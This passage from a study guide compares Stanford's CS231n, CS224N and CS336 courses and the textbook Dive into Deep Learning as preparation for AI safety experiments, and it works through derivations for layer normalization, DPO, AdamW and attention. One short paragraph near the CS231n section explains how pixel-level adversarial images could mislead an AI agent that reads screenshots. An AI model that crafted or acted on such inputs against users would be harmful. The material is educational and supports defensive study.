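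The 2017 course was about convolutional networks, which then dominated the field. Stanford's *Assignment 3* (2021) already included transformers and self-supervised learning. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled images by doing a task made from the images themselves, such as filling in hidden patches. Language models are pretrained the same way, by predicting the next token. For image generation, students in 2024 built generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to detect the fakes. In 2026 they build a model that draws emojis from text.

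### What CS231n students derive and code

Three assignments count for 45% of the grade, an exam for 20% and the project for 35%. In Stanford's *Assignment 1* (2026), students write several image classifiers in NumPy, starting with one that gives each new image the label of the most similar training images. The code has to be vectorized, meaning that it works on whole arrays instead of looping over their entries. The squared distance between two images a and b can be written as

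‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a · b

Comparing 500 test images with 5,000 training images requires 2.5 million distances, but one matrix multiplication gives all the dot products needed to compute them. An interpretability researcher can use the same method to find which of thousands of prompts produce similar activations.

Stanford's *Assignment 2* (2025) requires code for backpropagation through several kinds of layer, including layer normalization, which GPT-2 also uses. Apart from a learned scale and shift, it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

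x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

The vector (1, 2, 3) becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and so does (10, 20, 30). If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x̂, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to x:

(g − mean(g) − x̂ · mean(g x̂)) / sd(x)

Here g x̂ means multiplying entry by entry. Setting g = (1, 0, 0) shows how the first output depends on the three inputs. The result is (0.204, −0.408, 0.204), so raising the second input by 0.1 lowers the first output by about 0.04, even though the first input is unchanged.

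This matters in Task A because the next layer of GPT-2 receives a normalized copy of x + αv. As α grows, that copy approaches normalized v, and the layer loses almost all information about the text. This is probably one reason strong steering produces gibberish.

Later in the same assignment, students move to PyTorch and train a convolutional network of their own design. They also write a recurrent network that captions images.

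CS231n no longer includes an exercise that would have suited safety researchers. In the 2021 course and Stanford's *Assignment 2* (2022), students kept a trained network fixed and computed gradients with respect to the pixels. These gradients can be used to make a saliency map, which shows which pixels affect a class score most. Repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the score produces a picture of what the network responds to. Much smaller changes can produce a fooling image, which looks normal to a person but makes the network misclassify it. Small changes are enough because their effects on the score add up across pixels. If a score were a dot product of 3,072 pixel values and weights with an average size of 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction would move the score by about 3.

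By 2024, neither Stanford's *Assignment 2* (2024) nor its *Assignment 3* (2024) included the exercise. In 2025, the topic shared one lecture with object detection and image segmentation.

### CS224N: from word vectors to reasoning

Stanford scheduled nineteen lectures for CS224N in winter 2026.

| Weeks | Lectures |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | History, word vectors, backpropagation, recurrent language models, transformers, project advice |
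| 4–5 | Pretraining, post-training, prompting and LoRA, agents |
| 6–7 | Evaluation, two lectures on reasoning, tokenization |
| 8–10 | Interpretability, social impacts, multimodal models, more on LoRA, open questions |

Four assignments, each with written questions and programming, make up 48% of the grade. Extra sessions introduce Python, PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Stanford recommends free introductory books to students with no background in neural networks.

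The word vectors in the first week come from a model called word2vec. It gives each word c a vector v_c and predicts which words o appear nearby:

P(o | c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_c)

This is softmax over dot products, the same calculation as the last step of GPT-2. Each training step moves v_c towards the vector of the word that appeared and away from the vectors of words the model wrongly predicted. Words used in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors, and differences between vectors can carry meaning. In the standard example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Task A applies the same idea to activations. An optional reading, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses*, reports that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings. Interpretability researchers now use a similar method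 to try to separate overlapping features in activations.

Students reach the transformer in the third week, whereas in Ng's five-course programme it comes at the very end. Pretraining follows in the fourth week, and then a lecture on SFT, RLHF and DPO. The mathematics of DPO starts from the RLHF objective, with its KL penalty of strength β. The best possible model under that objective satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

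where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), the constant cancels, and the model can learn from the pairs without a separate reward model:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b))])

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The bracketed term is then 5, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would also be 0.47 if both log-probabilities had fallen, the preferred answer's by 1 and the rejected one's by 6. DPO can therefore make the preferred answer less likely even as the loss falls, and a learner who has done this derivation will know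 to check both log-probabilities.

The lecture on efficient adaptation covers LoRA, as does a later guest lecture by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, "Tinker and LoRA Without Regret". These two lectures are the most directly useful for Task B.

The two lectures on reasoning start with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. A simple improvement is to sample several answers and take the most common one. If a model were right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and its errors were independent, a majority of five answers would be right 68% of the time. Real errors tend to repeat, so the gain is usually smaller. The readings then move to RLVR, with the report on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, and DAPO, a method that avoids zero advantages by leaving out questions for which the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

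### Interpretability, evaluation and safety

CS224N devotes a lecture to evaluation. The readings include MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and AlpacaEval, in which one language model judges another's answers. AlpacaEval resembles the scoring method in Task B. But the readings are mainly about measuring how capable or helpful a model is, so a learner would still have to work out how to measure an unwanted tendency and what to compare it with.

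Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the 2026 lecture on interpretability. Her suggested readings concern how people can learn new concepts from AI systems. One describes extracting concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters. Another describes introducing a new word to a language model by training only that word's vector. This method is related to steering but acts at the input instead of a middle layer. These readings belong to a different tradition from the circuit analysis that most mechanistic interpretability courses teach. The lecture came five days after the last assignment was due, so students practised interpretability only if they chose it for their project.

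The CS224N lecture closest to safety covers social impacts and risks. The course has no lecture devoted to misaligned goals, AI control or scalable oversight. CS231n has less on safety, and no lecture devoted to interpretability or evaluation. It ends with a lecture on human-centred AI, which Fei-Fei Li gave in 2025. In 2022 the course also had a guest lecture on fairness by Olga Russakovsky of Princeton, but this was no longer on the 2025 list.

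### The final projects

The project counts for 49% of the grade in CS224N. Students either write a small version of GPT-2 or choose their own project involving human language and deep learning. Those who write GPT-2 will know exactly where the residual stream is, which is most of what Task A requires. Task B could be a custom project. In 2026, students had six weeks between the release of the proposal instructions and the final deadline, and they received feedback on their plans and first results.

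Task B would be acceptable in CS231n only if the model worked with images, because Stanford requires every project to involve visual data and tells students that purely linguistic work "is not a good choice". The final report is six to eight pages in the style of a conference paper. Methods and experiments each count for 30% of its mark, and Stanford suggests experiments such as ablations, in which the researcher removes one component at a time to see what it contributed.

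The advice on choosing a project is useful to any beginner in research. Eyzaguirre (2026), in *Final Project Overview*, warns against spending weeks collecting data instead of testing hypotheses, or stitching together someone else's code while adding little. A project need not be new or beat the best existing system, but students have to interpret their results, not just plot a loss curve. Reproducing a system that nobody has published openly can count as a contribution. Two of the 2026 teaching assistants list interpretability as a speciality. In 2025, two students studied the features inside a vision-language model using sparse autoencoders, networks that try to split activations into separate, interpretable parts.

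People who study CS224N on their own get the assignment instructions but no feedback, because Stanford grades only enrolled students' work. The paid online version, *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning*, cost $1,950 in 2026 and took 10 to 15 hours a week for ten weeks. The total of 100 to 150 hours is also a reasonable estimate for someone who does the free assignments seriously.

### The trap of old recordings

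The newest public lecture videos are older than the newest course pages. For CS224N, Stanford links to recordings from 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023 and spring 2024, but none from 2025 or 2026. A learner who picks an older playlist from a search result may not notice how much is missing, including a few well-known papers published after the lectures were recorded.

| Topic | First published | CS224N recordings too old to cover it |
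|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 2017 |
| LoRA | June 2021 | 2017, 2019, 2021 |
| DPO | May 2023 | 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | All of them |

The 2021 lectures teach how transformers work, but they omit the method that makes Task B affordable and cover little of the post-training that shaped the model to be changed in that task. The spring 2024 edition is a much better choice, though its default project still used BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words and does not write text from left to right. The best free version of the course is therefore the spring 2024 videos combined with the 2026 slides, readings and assignments for everything newer.

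Li and colleagues put the 2026 CS231n recordings on an internal Stanford site, but the spring 2025 videos are public. They were the first public release since 2017, according to Data Party THU's *What’s New in Stanford’s CS231n 2025*. A student who follows the 2017 videos by mistake would miss eight years of major developments. Class Central's *Stanford University CS231n, Spring 2017* lists a lecture on recurrent networks, but the transformer appeared only as that term was ending, and the models that connect images with text came later.

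The newer assignments no longer include the network visualization exercise, so a learner interested in interpretability could watch the 2025 lectures and do that exercise from the 2022 assignments.

### Who should take which course

| Skill | CS231n | CS224N |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor programming | Very strong | Strong |
| Training loops | Very strong, including gradients by hand | Strong |
| Transformer internals | One lecture and some homework | A lecture, and GPT-2 in the default project |
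| Tokenization and sampling | Little | A lecture on tokenization, practice with text generation |
| Post-training | Little | SFT, RLHF, DPO, LoRA and reasoning |
| Model libraries | PyTorch | PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers |
| Experimental design and statistics | Validation, ablations, a full report | Evaluation, a full report |

After CS224N with the GPT-2 project, a learner could do Task A within a few days and would understand every stage of Task B, but would still need to design the matched control and repeat the training with several seeds. CS231n graduates would have more to learn for both tasks, because they have mostly worked with images. The CS231n assignments are excellent practice in backpropagation, and someone who wants only that practice could do the first assignment and the normalization exercises from the second, then switch to CS224N.

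Taking all of CS231n makes sense for people who want to study models that process images as well as text. *Vision + Language (and Foundation Models)* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) explains how such models work, starting with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million images and their captions. One network turns each image into a vector, and another turns each caption into a vector. For a batch of N pairs, the training code computes all N² dot products between image and caption vectors and applies softmax, so that the networks learn to match each image with its own caption in the batch and each caption with its own image.

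This objective explains why CLIP cannot reliably distinguish "there is a mug in some grass" from "there is some grass in a mug". Even a batch of 32,000 pairs is unlikely to contain both captions, so training rarely requires the model to tell them apart. Safety researchers often need to reason this way, from what the loss rewards to what the model fails to learn.

LLaVA, another model in the lecture, connects CLIP to a language model. One added matrix converts CLIP's vectors for the patches of an image into vectors that the language model can process alongside its word tokens. The image thus enters the residual stream, where the methods of Task A apply. A learner could compute a happiness vector from photographs of happy and sad faces, add it while the model writes about something neutral, and see whether the text becomes happier.

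Images also create their own safety problem. An attacker with access to a model's parameters can follow the gradient directly to change pixels by tiny amounts, as in the old exercise on fooling images, whereas an attack through text has to search among whole tokens. An AI agent that operates a computer by reading screenshots might encounter an image altered this way on any web page. People who want to work on that problem, or on robots, will use most of what CS231n teaches, while those who expect to work only with text can skip about half of its lectures.

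## Who should take Stanford's CS336, and what does it demand?

CS336, Language Modeling from Scratch, is the most demanding of the general courses. Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who teach it, modelled it on operating systems courses in which students write a whole operating system. The Spring 2026 edition ran from 30 March to 3 June, with nineteen lectures and five assignments. Students had to apply because limited computing power restricts enrolment. However, the lectures are on YouTube and anyone can download the assignments. For someone studying alone, CS336 is therefore more up to date than CS224N, whose free videos end in 2024.

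According to the Stanford CS336 course page, students need to be proficient in Python and software engineering, know PyTorch well, and understand basic systems concepts such as the memory hierarchy. They also need college calculus and linear algebra, basic probability, and an earlier machine learning course such as CS224N. They get very little starter code and write at least ten times as much code as in other classes.

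### Assignment 1: a language model from scratch

*CS336 Assignment 1 (basics)* (2026) requires students to write the tokenizer, attention, loss, optimizer and training loop themselves, starting from an empty folder and a set of tests. They may use PyTorch's arrays and autograd but almost none of its ready-made network parts.

The tokenizer starts with the 256 possible bytes and merges common pairs, as in Karpathy's last lecture. Before counting pairs, the code splits the text into rough words, each keeping the space before it, and merges cannot cross their boundaries. This is why GPT-2 has different tokens for "happy" with and without a space before it.

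The CS336 transformer is closer to current open-weight models than GPT-2 is. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. The CS336 model instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so position enters only inside attention. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation and the angle is 0.1 radians per position. If they are two positions apart, their dot product is cos 0.2, or 0.98, wherever they occur in the text. At ten positions apart, it is cos 1, or 0.54. In Task A, GPT-2's position vectors are part of the activations that the learner averages, which is another reason to use happy and sad prompts of similar length.

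Students also write AdamW, the optimizer that most language model developers use in some form. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − αₜ m / (√v + ε)

Here αₜ is the learning rate with a correction for the early steps, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. At the first step, m/√v depends only on the sign of the gradient, so the parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate whether the gradient is 0.001 or 10. Plain gradient descent would move it 10,000 times as far in the second case. When a learner fine-tunes a model in Task B on text the model already predicts well, the gradients will be small, but AdamW can still change the model noticeably.

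Students then train a model with about 17 million parameters on short children's stories and change one part at a time. They remove the normalization, move it to where the original transformer had it, leave out position information, and replace the gated feed-forward network with a simpler one. The last comparison is a useful lesson in experimental design because it matches the two networks' sizes. For vectors of width d, the gated network has three matrices of (8/3)d² parameters each and the simpler one has two of 4d², so both have 8d² in total. If the sizes differed, the larger network might perform better just because of its size. The matched control in Task B follows the same reasoning.

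The staff allow half an hour of processor time for each of these experiments, and one training run takes 20 to 30 minutes. A student who stays within that limit can try only one random seed, so they cannot tell a small improvement from luck.

### How much does a training run cost?

CS336 students learn to estimate the cost of a run before they start it. In a matrix product, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations for N parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as many. Training on D tokens therefore requires roughly

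C ≈ 6ND

floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The rule leaves out some of the work inside attention, which matters more for long texts.

To choose D, a common rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla study is 20 tokens per parameter, as Clawdemy's *Practice*, a tutorial on scaling laws, explains. A model with a billion parameters would then train on 20 billion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²⁰

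The Assignment 1 handout gives a peak speed of 495 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 processor at one common precision, and includes an exercise in which a program reaches half of that. At that rate, 2.475 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes about 485,000 seconds, or 135 hours. In March 2026, the newer B200 cost between $4.99 and $7.49 an hour, so 135 hours would cost about $670 to $1,010. This estimate is cautious because a B200 is faster than an H100.

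With D = 20N, training compute is 120N², so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute. Developers often train smaller models on more data than this rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

By the same formula, Task B is cheap. Suppose the 6,000 training examples average 300 tokens and the model has 7 billion parameters. Training then requires about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which takes five minutes at the same speed and costs roughly 50 cents. LoRA saves about a third of that because the backward pass doesn't compute gradients for the frozen matrices. Even if the code ran ten times slower, training would cost about $5, so a learner can afford the control and several seeds.

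Small runs often fall far short of the theoretical speed. For the 17-million-parameter model, which trains on 328 million tokens, the formula gives a little over two minutes, but the staff expect 20 to 30 minutes on a B200. Small matrices leave much of the processor idle, and the formula omits the time needed to move numbers in and out of memory.

Memory traffic also explains why a learner should generate the answers for Task B in batches. The processor has to read every parameter to generate one token, which means reading 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. At 3 terabytes a second, this takes about 4.7 milliseconds, so a 200-token answer takes almost a second, and fifty answers generated one after another take about 47 seconds. In a batch, the processor uses each reading of the parameters for all fifty answers, so the whole set can take little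 longer than one answer.

### Assignments 2 to 4: speed, scale and data

In *CS336 Assignment 2 (systems)* (2025), students measure which parts of their model take the most time and make it faster. The main exercise is to write FlashAttention-2, a faster way to compute attention, in Triton, a language for programming graphics processors. Ordinary attention code stores a weight for every pair of tokens. For a text of 16,384 tokens, that is 268 million weights per attention head, and moving them to and from memory takes most of the time.

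FlashAttention avoids storing them by processing the keys and values in blocks. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, and the code has not seen them all yet. It therefore keeps the highest score so far (m), a running sum (l) and a running output (o). For a new score s with value vector v, and m′ = max(m, s):

l ← l · exp(m − m′) + exp(s − m′)

o ← o · exp(m − m′) + exp(s − m′) · v

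Suppose the scores are 1 and then 2. After the first, m = 1, l = 1 and o = v₁. The second raises the maximum to 2, so the code multiplies the old totals by exp(−1), or 0.368, and adds the new term. Now l = 1.368 and o = 0.368v₁ + v₂, and dividing o by l gives 0.27v₁ + 0.73v₂, the same result as ordinary softmax. Interpretability researchers who want to see the attention weights usually have to switch this method off, because the program never keeps the full table of them.

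The rest of the assignment is about training on several processors. In the simplest arrangement, each processor holds a copy of the model, computes gradients on its share of the batch and averages them with the other processors' gradients. Students also divide AdamW's running averages among the processors to save memory. In New York University's modified version, *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 2* (2026), the list of things to implement includes only the measurements and the attention code. A learner with one processor could reasonably skip the multi-processor work too.

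The third assignment is about scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs and used to predict larger ones. Students send settings to a training service and use the results to find the best model size at each compute budget. Under the 20-token rule, the best size for a budget of C operations is √(C/120) parameters, which gives 10 million parameters for 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations and 100 million for 1.2 × 10¹⁸. On a plot with logarithmic axes these points lie on a straight line, which students extend to the budget of the large run. In 2025, Stanford CS336 gave students 2 × 10¹⁸ operations for the small runs and set the budget for the large run at 10¹⁹, for which the rule gives a model of about 290 million parameters.

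Prediction matters more as runs get larger. *CS336 2026 Lecture 2* (2026), a set of notes on the course, describes a Marin project run of 10²³ operations whose loss matched the forecast. At the prices and speed above, such a run would cost between $560,000 and $840,000. But a good forecast of the loss does not predict how a model will behave. Researchers still disagree about whether model size has any effect on emergent misalignment.

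In the fourth assignment, students turn raw pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, into training data by filtering them and removing duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. Near-copies are harder, and a common way to find them is MinHash, which treats each page as a set of short phrases, gives every phrase a random number and compares the lowest number on each page. If two pages contain 100 distinct phrases in total and share 80 of them, their lowest numbers match with probability 0.8. Repeating this with 100 random numberings estimates the overlap to within about four percentage points, without comparing the pages phrase by phrase.

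A safety researcher needs a similar check on a much smaller scale. If Task B's training data contained near-copies of the test questions, the questions would no longer be unrelated to the training, and a high rate of bad answers would show very little about generalization.

### Assignment 5: reasoning and an optional safety part

The last assignment applies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to mathematical problems. In NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026), adapted from the Stanford version, students test a model on competition problems before any extra training, fine-tune it, and then use GRPO to reward correct answers. They write the training methods themselves, whereas Karpathy's nanochat supplies finished code to read.

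An optional second part covers what the course page calls "safety alignment methods such as DPO". In the 2025 version, *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)*, students tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on several evaluation datasets, fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and then trained it on preference pairs. This is the closest the course comes to Task B, because students measure the model before they change it. To turn it into Task B, a learner would have to change the training data and test questions and add a matched control.

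### What "alignment" means on a syllabus

Most of what CS336 has called alignment is post-training. Stanford CS336 (2025) listed three lectures under "Alignment", one on SFT and RLHF and two on reinforcement learning. In 2026, the course called the corresponding lectures "Mid/post-training (SFT/RLHF)" and "Post-training - RLVR", and kept the old label only for lecture 17, "Alignment - multimodality".

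Other universities use "alignment" in a similar way. In the default project for CSE 5525 (2026), students do supervised fine-tuning, then "alignment" with preferences or reward signals, and then evaluate helpfulness, safety and robustness. The University of Washington's *CSED 503, Spring 2026* (2026) schedules "Posttraining; Alignment" two weeks before "LLM Safety". At Linköping University in Sweden, Heintz's lecture *Fine-tuning and Alignment* (2026) covers instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO, along with pruning and distillation, two ways of making models smaller.

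The two uses of "alignment" overlap because RLHF and DPO train a model towards what people prefer. But the label now also covers training that rewards correct answers to maths problems. A model can learn to solve equations this way without becoming more honest, and its reward doesn't depend on whether it would resist being switched off. UMass' *CS 690S* (2026), a course called AI Alignment, is closer to what safety researchers mean by the term, because it is about matching the objectives and behaviour of AI agents to human values. It therefore helps newcomers to read the list of topics before counting a lecture on alignment as safety study.

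### What an outsider can do

In a June 2026 Hacker News discussion, the teaching assistant Marcel Rød explained which parts of the course people can do at home. His advice and the course page suggest the following.

| Assignment | For a learner without Stanford's computers |
|---|---|
| 1. Basics | Runs entirely on a local machine, even without a graphics processor |
| 2. Systems | Mostly a few hours of rented time; some parts need a processor that supports Triton |
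| 3. Scaling | Hard without substantial resources since the 2026 rewrite |
| 4. Data | Write and test locally, rent a processor for the training run |
| 5. Post-training | Write and test locally, rent a processor for the training runs |

Rød estimated the total cost at around $200 for someone who rents processors without being too careful, and under $50 for someone willing to scale down many of the problems. He was also working on free simulated experiments for the third assignment.

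For the first assignment, the staff allow 17 hours on a B200 GPU. Ten of those hours are for a competition to reach the lowest loss after 45 minutes of training, which looks optional and which outsiders can easily skip. The other seven hours cost between $35 and $52. The staff also used the same code to train a reduced version on an Apple laptop with an M4 Max chip, which took 36 minutes for 41 million tokens. Its loss was 1.80, compared with a target of 1.45 for the full run. That is like choosing among six equally likely tokens instead of four, and the laptop model's stories were less fluent.

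Time is a bigger obstacle than money. One person in the discussion had a decent foundation in deep learning and still took several months of evenings and weekends to finish most of the 2025 edition. Another spent a year on the first two assignments alone. A study group that watched one lecture a week shrank from more than 30 people to 8. People who chose to comment are presumably more motivated than most, and even they found the course slow. Setting up a rented processor can also take hours, and one commenter's Mac froze and had to restart when a program used too much memory.

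### The rule on AI coding tools

Students may ask an AI assistant about concepts or look up how a library function works, but they may not have it write any part of an assignment. The staff explain that AI "can solve many parts of the assignments fully autonomously", which makes it harder to engage with the material and learn from it. They also urge students to turn off AI autocomplete, because earlier students found this helped.

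CS336 students who use a coding agent have to give it the course's instruction file, *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford* (2026). The agent must not write Python or pseudocode, edit the student's files or point to other people's solutions. It may explain error messages, ask what the student has tried and suggest tests. If the student's attention code isn't working, for example, the agent could suggest printing the scores for a three-token sequence before and after masking.

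One of the file's examples of good help also shows how an AI tutor can mislead a beginner. A student asks how to speed up a slow tokenizer, and the agent recommends measuring the communication between graphics processors. That advice is for distributed training, and following it could waste an afternoon. The Assignment 1 handout gives the useful answer, which is to update only the pair counts that each merge changes.

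Commenters on prakashqwerty's *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford*, another Hacker News thread, doubted that anyone could enforce the rules, since students can use a different model. Rød said the staff do catch people. Stanford's computing service records how the code changes between runs, and 300 new lines in five minutes prompts a review. Nobody checks people who study at home, so they decide whether to follow the rules.

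The rule is a good one for the parts a learner wants to understand. One commenter, a self-described ordinary backend engineer, used Claude to build an improved version of GPT-1 and reproduced most of the original results in an hour on a gaming computer. A working model is therefore no longer much evidence that its owner understands it. But a home learner loses little by letting an assistant install software or configure a rented machine.

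### Is it worth the months?

The schedule shows what the course is for.

| Subject | Lectures in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Processors, kernels (programs for graphics processors) and parallelism | 4 |
| Scaling laws | 2 |
| Resource accounting and inference | 2 |
| Tokenization and architecture | 3 |
| Data | 2 |
| Post-training | 2 |
| Evaluation | 1 |
| "Alignment - multimodality" | 1 |
| Guest lectures | 2 |

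CS336 spends six lectures on kernels, parallelism and scaling, and one on evaluation. If both post-training lectures are grouped with evaluation as lectures on model behaviour, the ratio is still two to one, and it is higher if resource accounting and inference are added to the first group. No lecture is devoted to interpretability.

This emphasis suits people who want to change how models are trained. A researcher who designs a new penalty for reward hacking, or filters dangerous material out of pretraining data, has to modify code that most people use unchanged. Someone who has written the loss, the optimizer and the reinforcement learning can more easily notice faults such as the KL penalty that does nothing on average. Large AI companies train models on many processors at once, so the second assignment also helps prepare students for engineering jobs on their training and safety teams.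 It is less certain how much employers value the finished assignments, since solutions are public, as they are for Ng's courses.

The case for taking CS336 is much weaker for interpretability and evaluations. GPT-2 Small runs on a laptop, and Task A requires no Triton, distributed training or scaling laws. CS336 can take a working person most of a year. It has no final project like CS224N's, so students rarely choose their own question. Someone who finishes it could do Task A in a day or two, after learning to read and change activations. They would thoroughly understand the training in Task B, but would still have to learn LoRA and design the control, the judge and the statistics.

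Most safety researchers would do better to take only part of the course. The first assignment teaches the transformer more thoroughly than any video series, and the fifth, with its optional part, is the most relevant to fine-tuning experiments. The lectures on resource accounting, inference, evaluation and post-training complement these assignments. One commenter found the reinforcement learning lectures the weakest part of CS336 and preferred lectures 5 and 6 of another Stanford course, CME 295. The second and third assignments can wait until a project is too slow or too large for one processor.

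## Which textbooks are worth using, and can one carry a whole course of study?

Someone who takes only parts of CS336 needs another source for the rest. A textbook is easier to search than a second set of lectures, uses one notation throughout and usually has more exercises. However, most deep learning textbooks give language models only a chapter or two, because they also cover many other topics, such as images.

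### Dive into Deep Learning

*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) teaches deep learning through notebooks that readers can run and change. Nearly every section is one notebook, with text, equations, code and exercises. Each links to a discussion page, and readers were still posting on the book's forum in November 2026.

According to its preface, *Dive into Deep Learning* assumes only modest linear algebra, calculus, probability and Python. It teaches most ideas when the reader needs them, and often provides a tool before fully explaining it. This resembles fast.ai's method, but the book also builds many components twice, first with little more than arrays and autograd, then with a library's ready-made parts. Later chapters rely on the library versions.

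In June 2026, GitPedia's *D2l en*, an automatic copy of the GitHub page for Dive into Deep Learning, still listed version 1.0.3, from 18 August 2023, as the newest release. Cambridge University Press prints the first volume. According to the project's *Releases*, the book gained material on GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the run-up to version 1.0, followed by a chapter on reinforcement learning and code in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. Version 1.0 also has code in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet, which its developers have since retired.

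By early December 2026, the website also had rewritten sections on attention and transformers, with code in PyTorch and JAX. Attention was in chapter 11 and now begins in chapter 10, so readers using an older reading list that gives only chapter numbers may open the wrong chapter.

### Attention, from first equation to working code

Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values*, one of the rewritten sections, introduces attention with a database of two records. Key 2 has the value 10, and key 5 has the value 20. An exact lookup for 4 finds nothing. A soft lookup scores each key by minus its squared distance from the query, which gives −4 and −1, and softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The result is the weighted average of the two values, about 19.5. It changes smoothly with the query, so gradient descent can train the part of the network that produces the query.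 In general,

Attention(q) = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(a(q, kᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(a(q, kⱼ))

and a is any function that scores a key against a query.

Transformers use a score that is cheaper to compute than a distance. Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention Scoring Functions*, from the 1.0 text, derives it by expanding the square:

−½‖q − k‖² = q · k − ½‖k‖² − ½‖q‖²

The last term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle term varies little if the network has normalized the keys, so the derivation drops it too, leaving the dot product. This is then divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d.

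Each of GPT-2 Small's attention heads uses vectors with 64 entries, so under these assumptions the dot products would have a standard deviation of 8. If two tokens' dot products differed by 8, softmax would give the higher one 99.97% of the weight. Dividing the dot products by 8 first would reduce that to 73%. Without the scaling, an untrained head would often put nearly all its weight on one token, and very little gradient would pass back through the softmax.

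The PyTorch code implements the same formula as Ng's transformer notebook in a few lines. It masks a position by replacing its score with −10⁶. The accompanying text wrongly describes this as changing the attention weights, which softmax has not produced yet. The great advantage of a textbook made of notebooks is that a confused reader can print the scores and the weights to see what happens.

The masking function hides every token after a row's valid length, so a row with a valid length of 3 can use only its first three tokens. Giving the queries in a text the lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on produces GPT-2's causal mask. But the function can't hide padding at the start of a row. When a program answers many prompts at once, as in Task B, it usually pads the shorter prompts at the start so that every prompt ends where its answer begins. The function would then keep the padding and hide the end of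 the prompt.

*Queries, Keys, and Values* also contains a useful warning for interpretability. Researchers often plot attention weights as a heatmap to see which tokens a layer uses. In one of the book's examples, three keys receive weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but the second key's value is (0, 0), so it affects the output only by reducing the weight left for the other two. A large weight therefore doesn't prove that a head passed on anything important, and a researcher has to intervene on the model to find out.

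The exercises go further. In one, adapted from a CS224N assignment, the reader looks for a query that averages two values out of ten. If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, the query c(k₁ + k₂) scores c with the two chosen keys and 0 with the other eight. The two keys' combined weight is

2exp(c) / (2exp(c) + 8)

which reaches 99% when c is about 6. A single head can therefore combine information from two tokens, and a heatmap that highlights both may be showing exactly that.

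### From attention to a language model

In Dive into Deep Learning's *Encoders, Decoders, and Cross-Attention*, another rewritten section, readers build several small transformers from the same kind of block. One of them fills in missing characters using the text on both sides. Its loss is about 1.5 in the middle of a 64-character window but about 2.4 at either end, where the context on one side is missing. The average loss would hide this difference, just as an average over all the test questions in Task B can hide that a single question produces most of the misaligned answers.

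Another model reverses strings of twelve letters, and its loss falls to 0.002 within 300 steps. Each output letter depends on one known input letter, so an interpretability student can check whether an attention heatmap points to that letter. But the encoder can copy a letter's information to another position before the decoder reads it, so a model that works perfectly may attend to a different position from the one the student expects.

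The rewritten blocks resemble those in current open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. They have a gated feed-forward network, like the one in CS336, and RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization. Apart from a learned scale, RMSNorm is

x / √mean(x²)

RMSNorm turns (1, 2, 3) into (0.46, 0.93, 1.39), whereas GPT-2's layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean, gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream therefore changes what the next layer receives in a model with RMSNorm, but not in GPT-2. When a learner repeats Task A on Qwen3, which uses RMSNorm, the part of a steering vector that is equal across all entries should start to matter.

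The 1.0 text is further from current practice. Its main example is the 2017 translation model, which normalizes after each addition, as in Ng's notebook. The GPT models appear in a twelve-page survey of pretraining at the end of the chapter. The book's table of contents lists no section on the rotated queries and keys of CS336, or on grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values. For a text of 1,024 tokens, one GPT-2 Small layer stores about 1.6 million numbers for the keys and values of its twelve heads. If every four heads shared a set, it would store about 393,000. Sharing also affects interpretability, because a researcher who edits one set of keys changes four heads at once.

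### Dive into Deep Learning as the backbone of self-study

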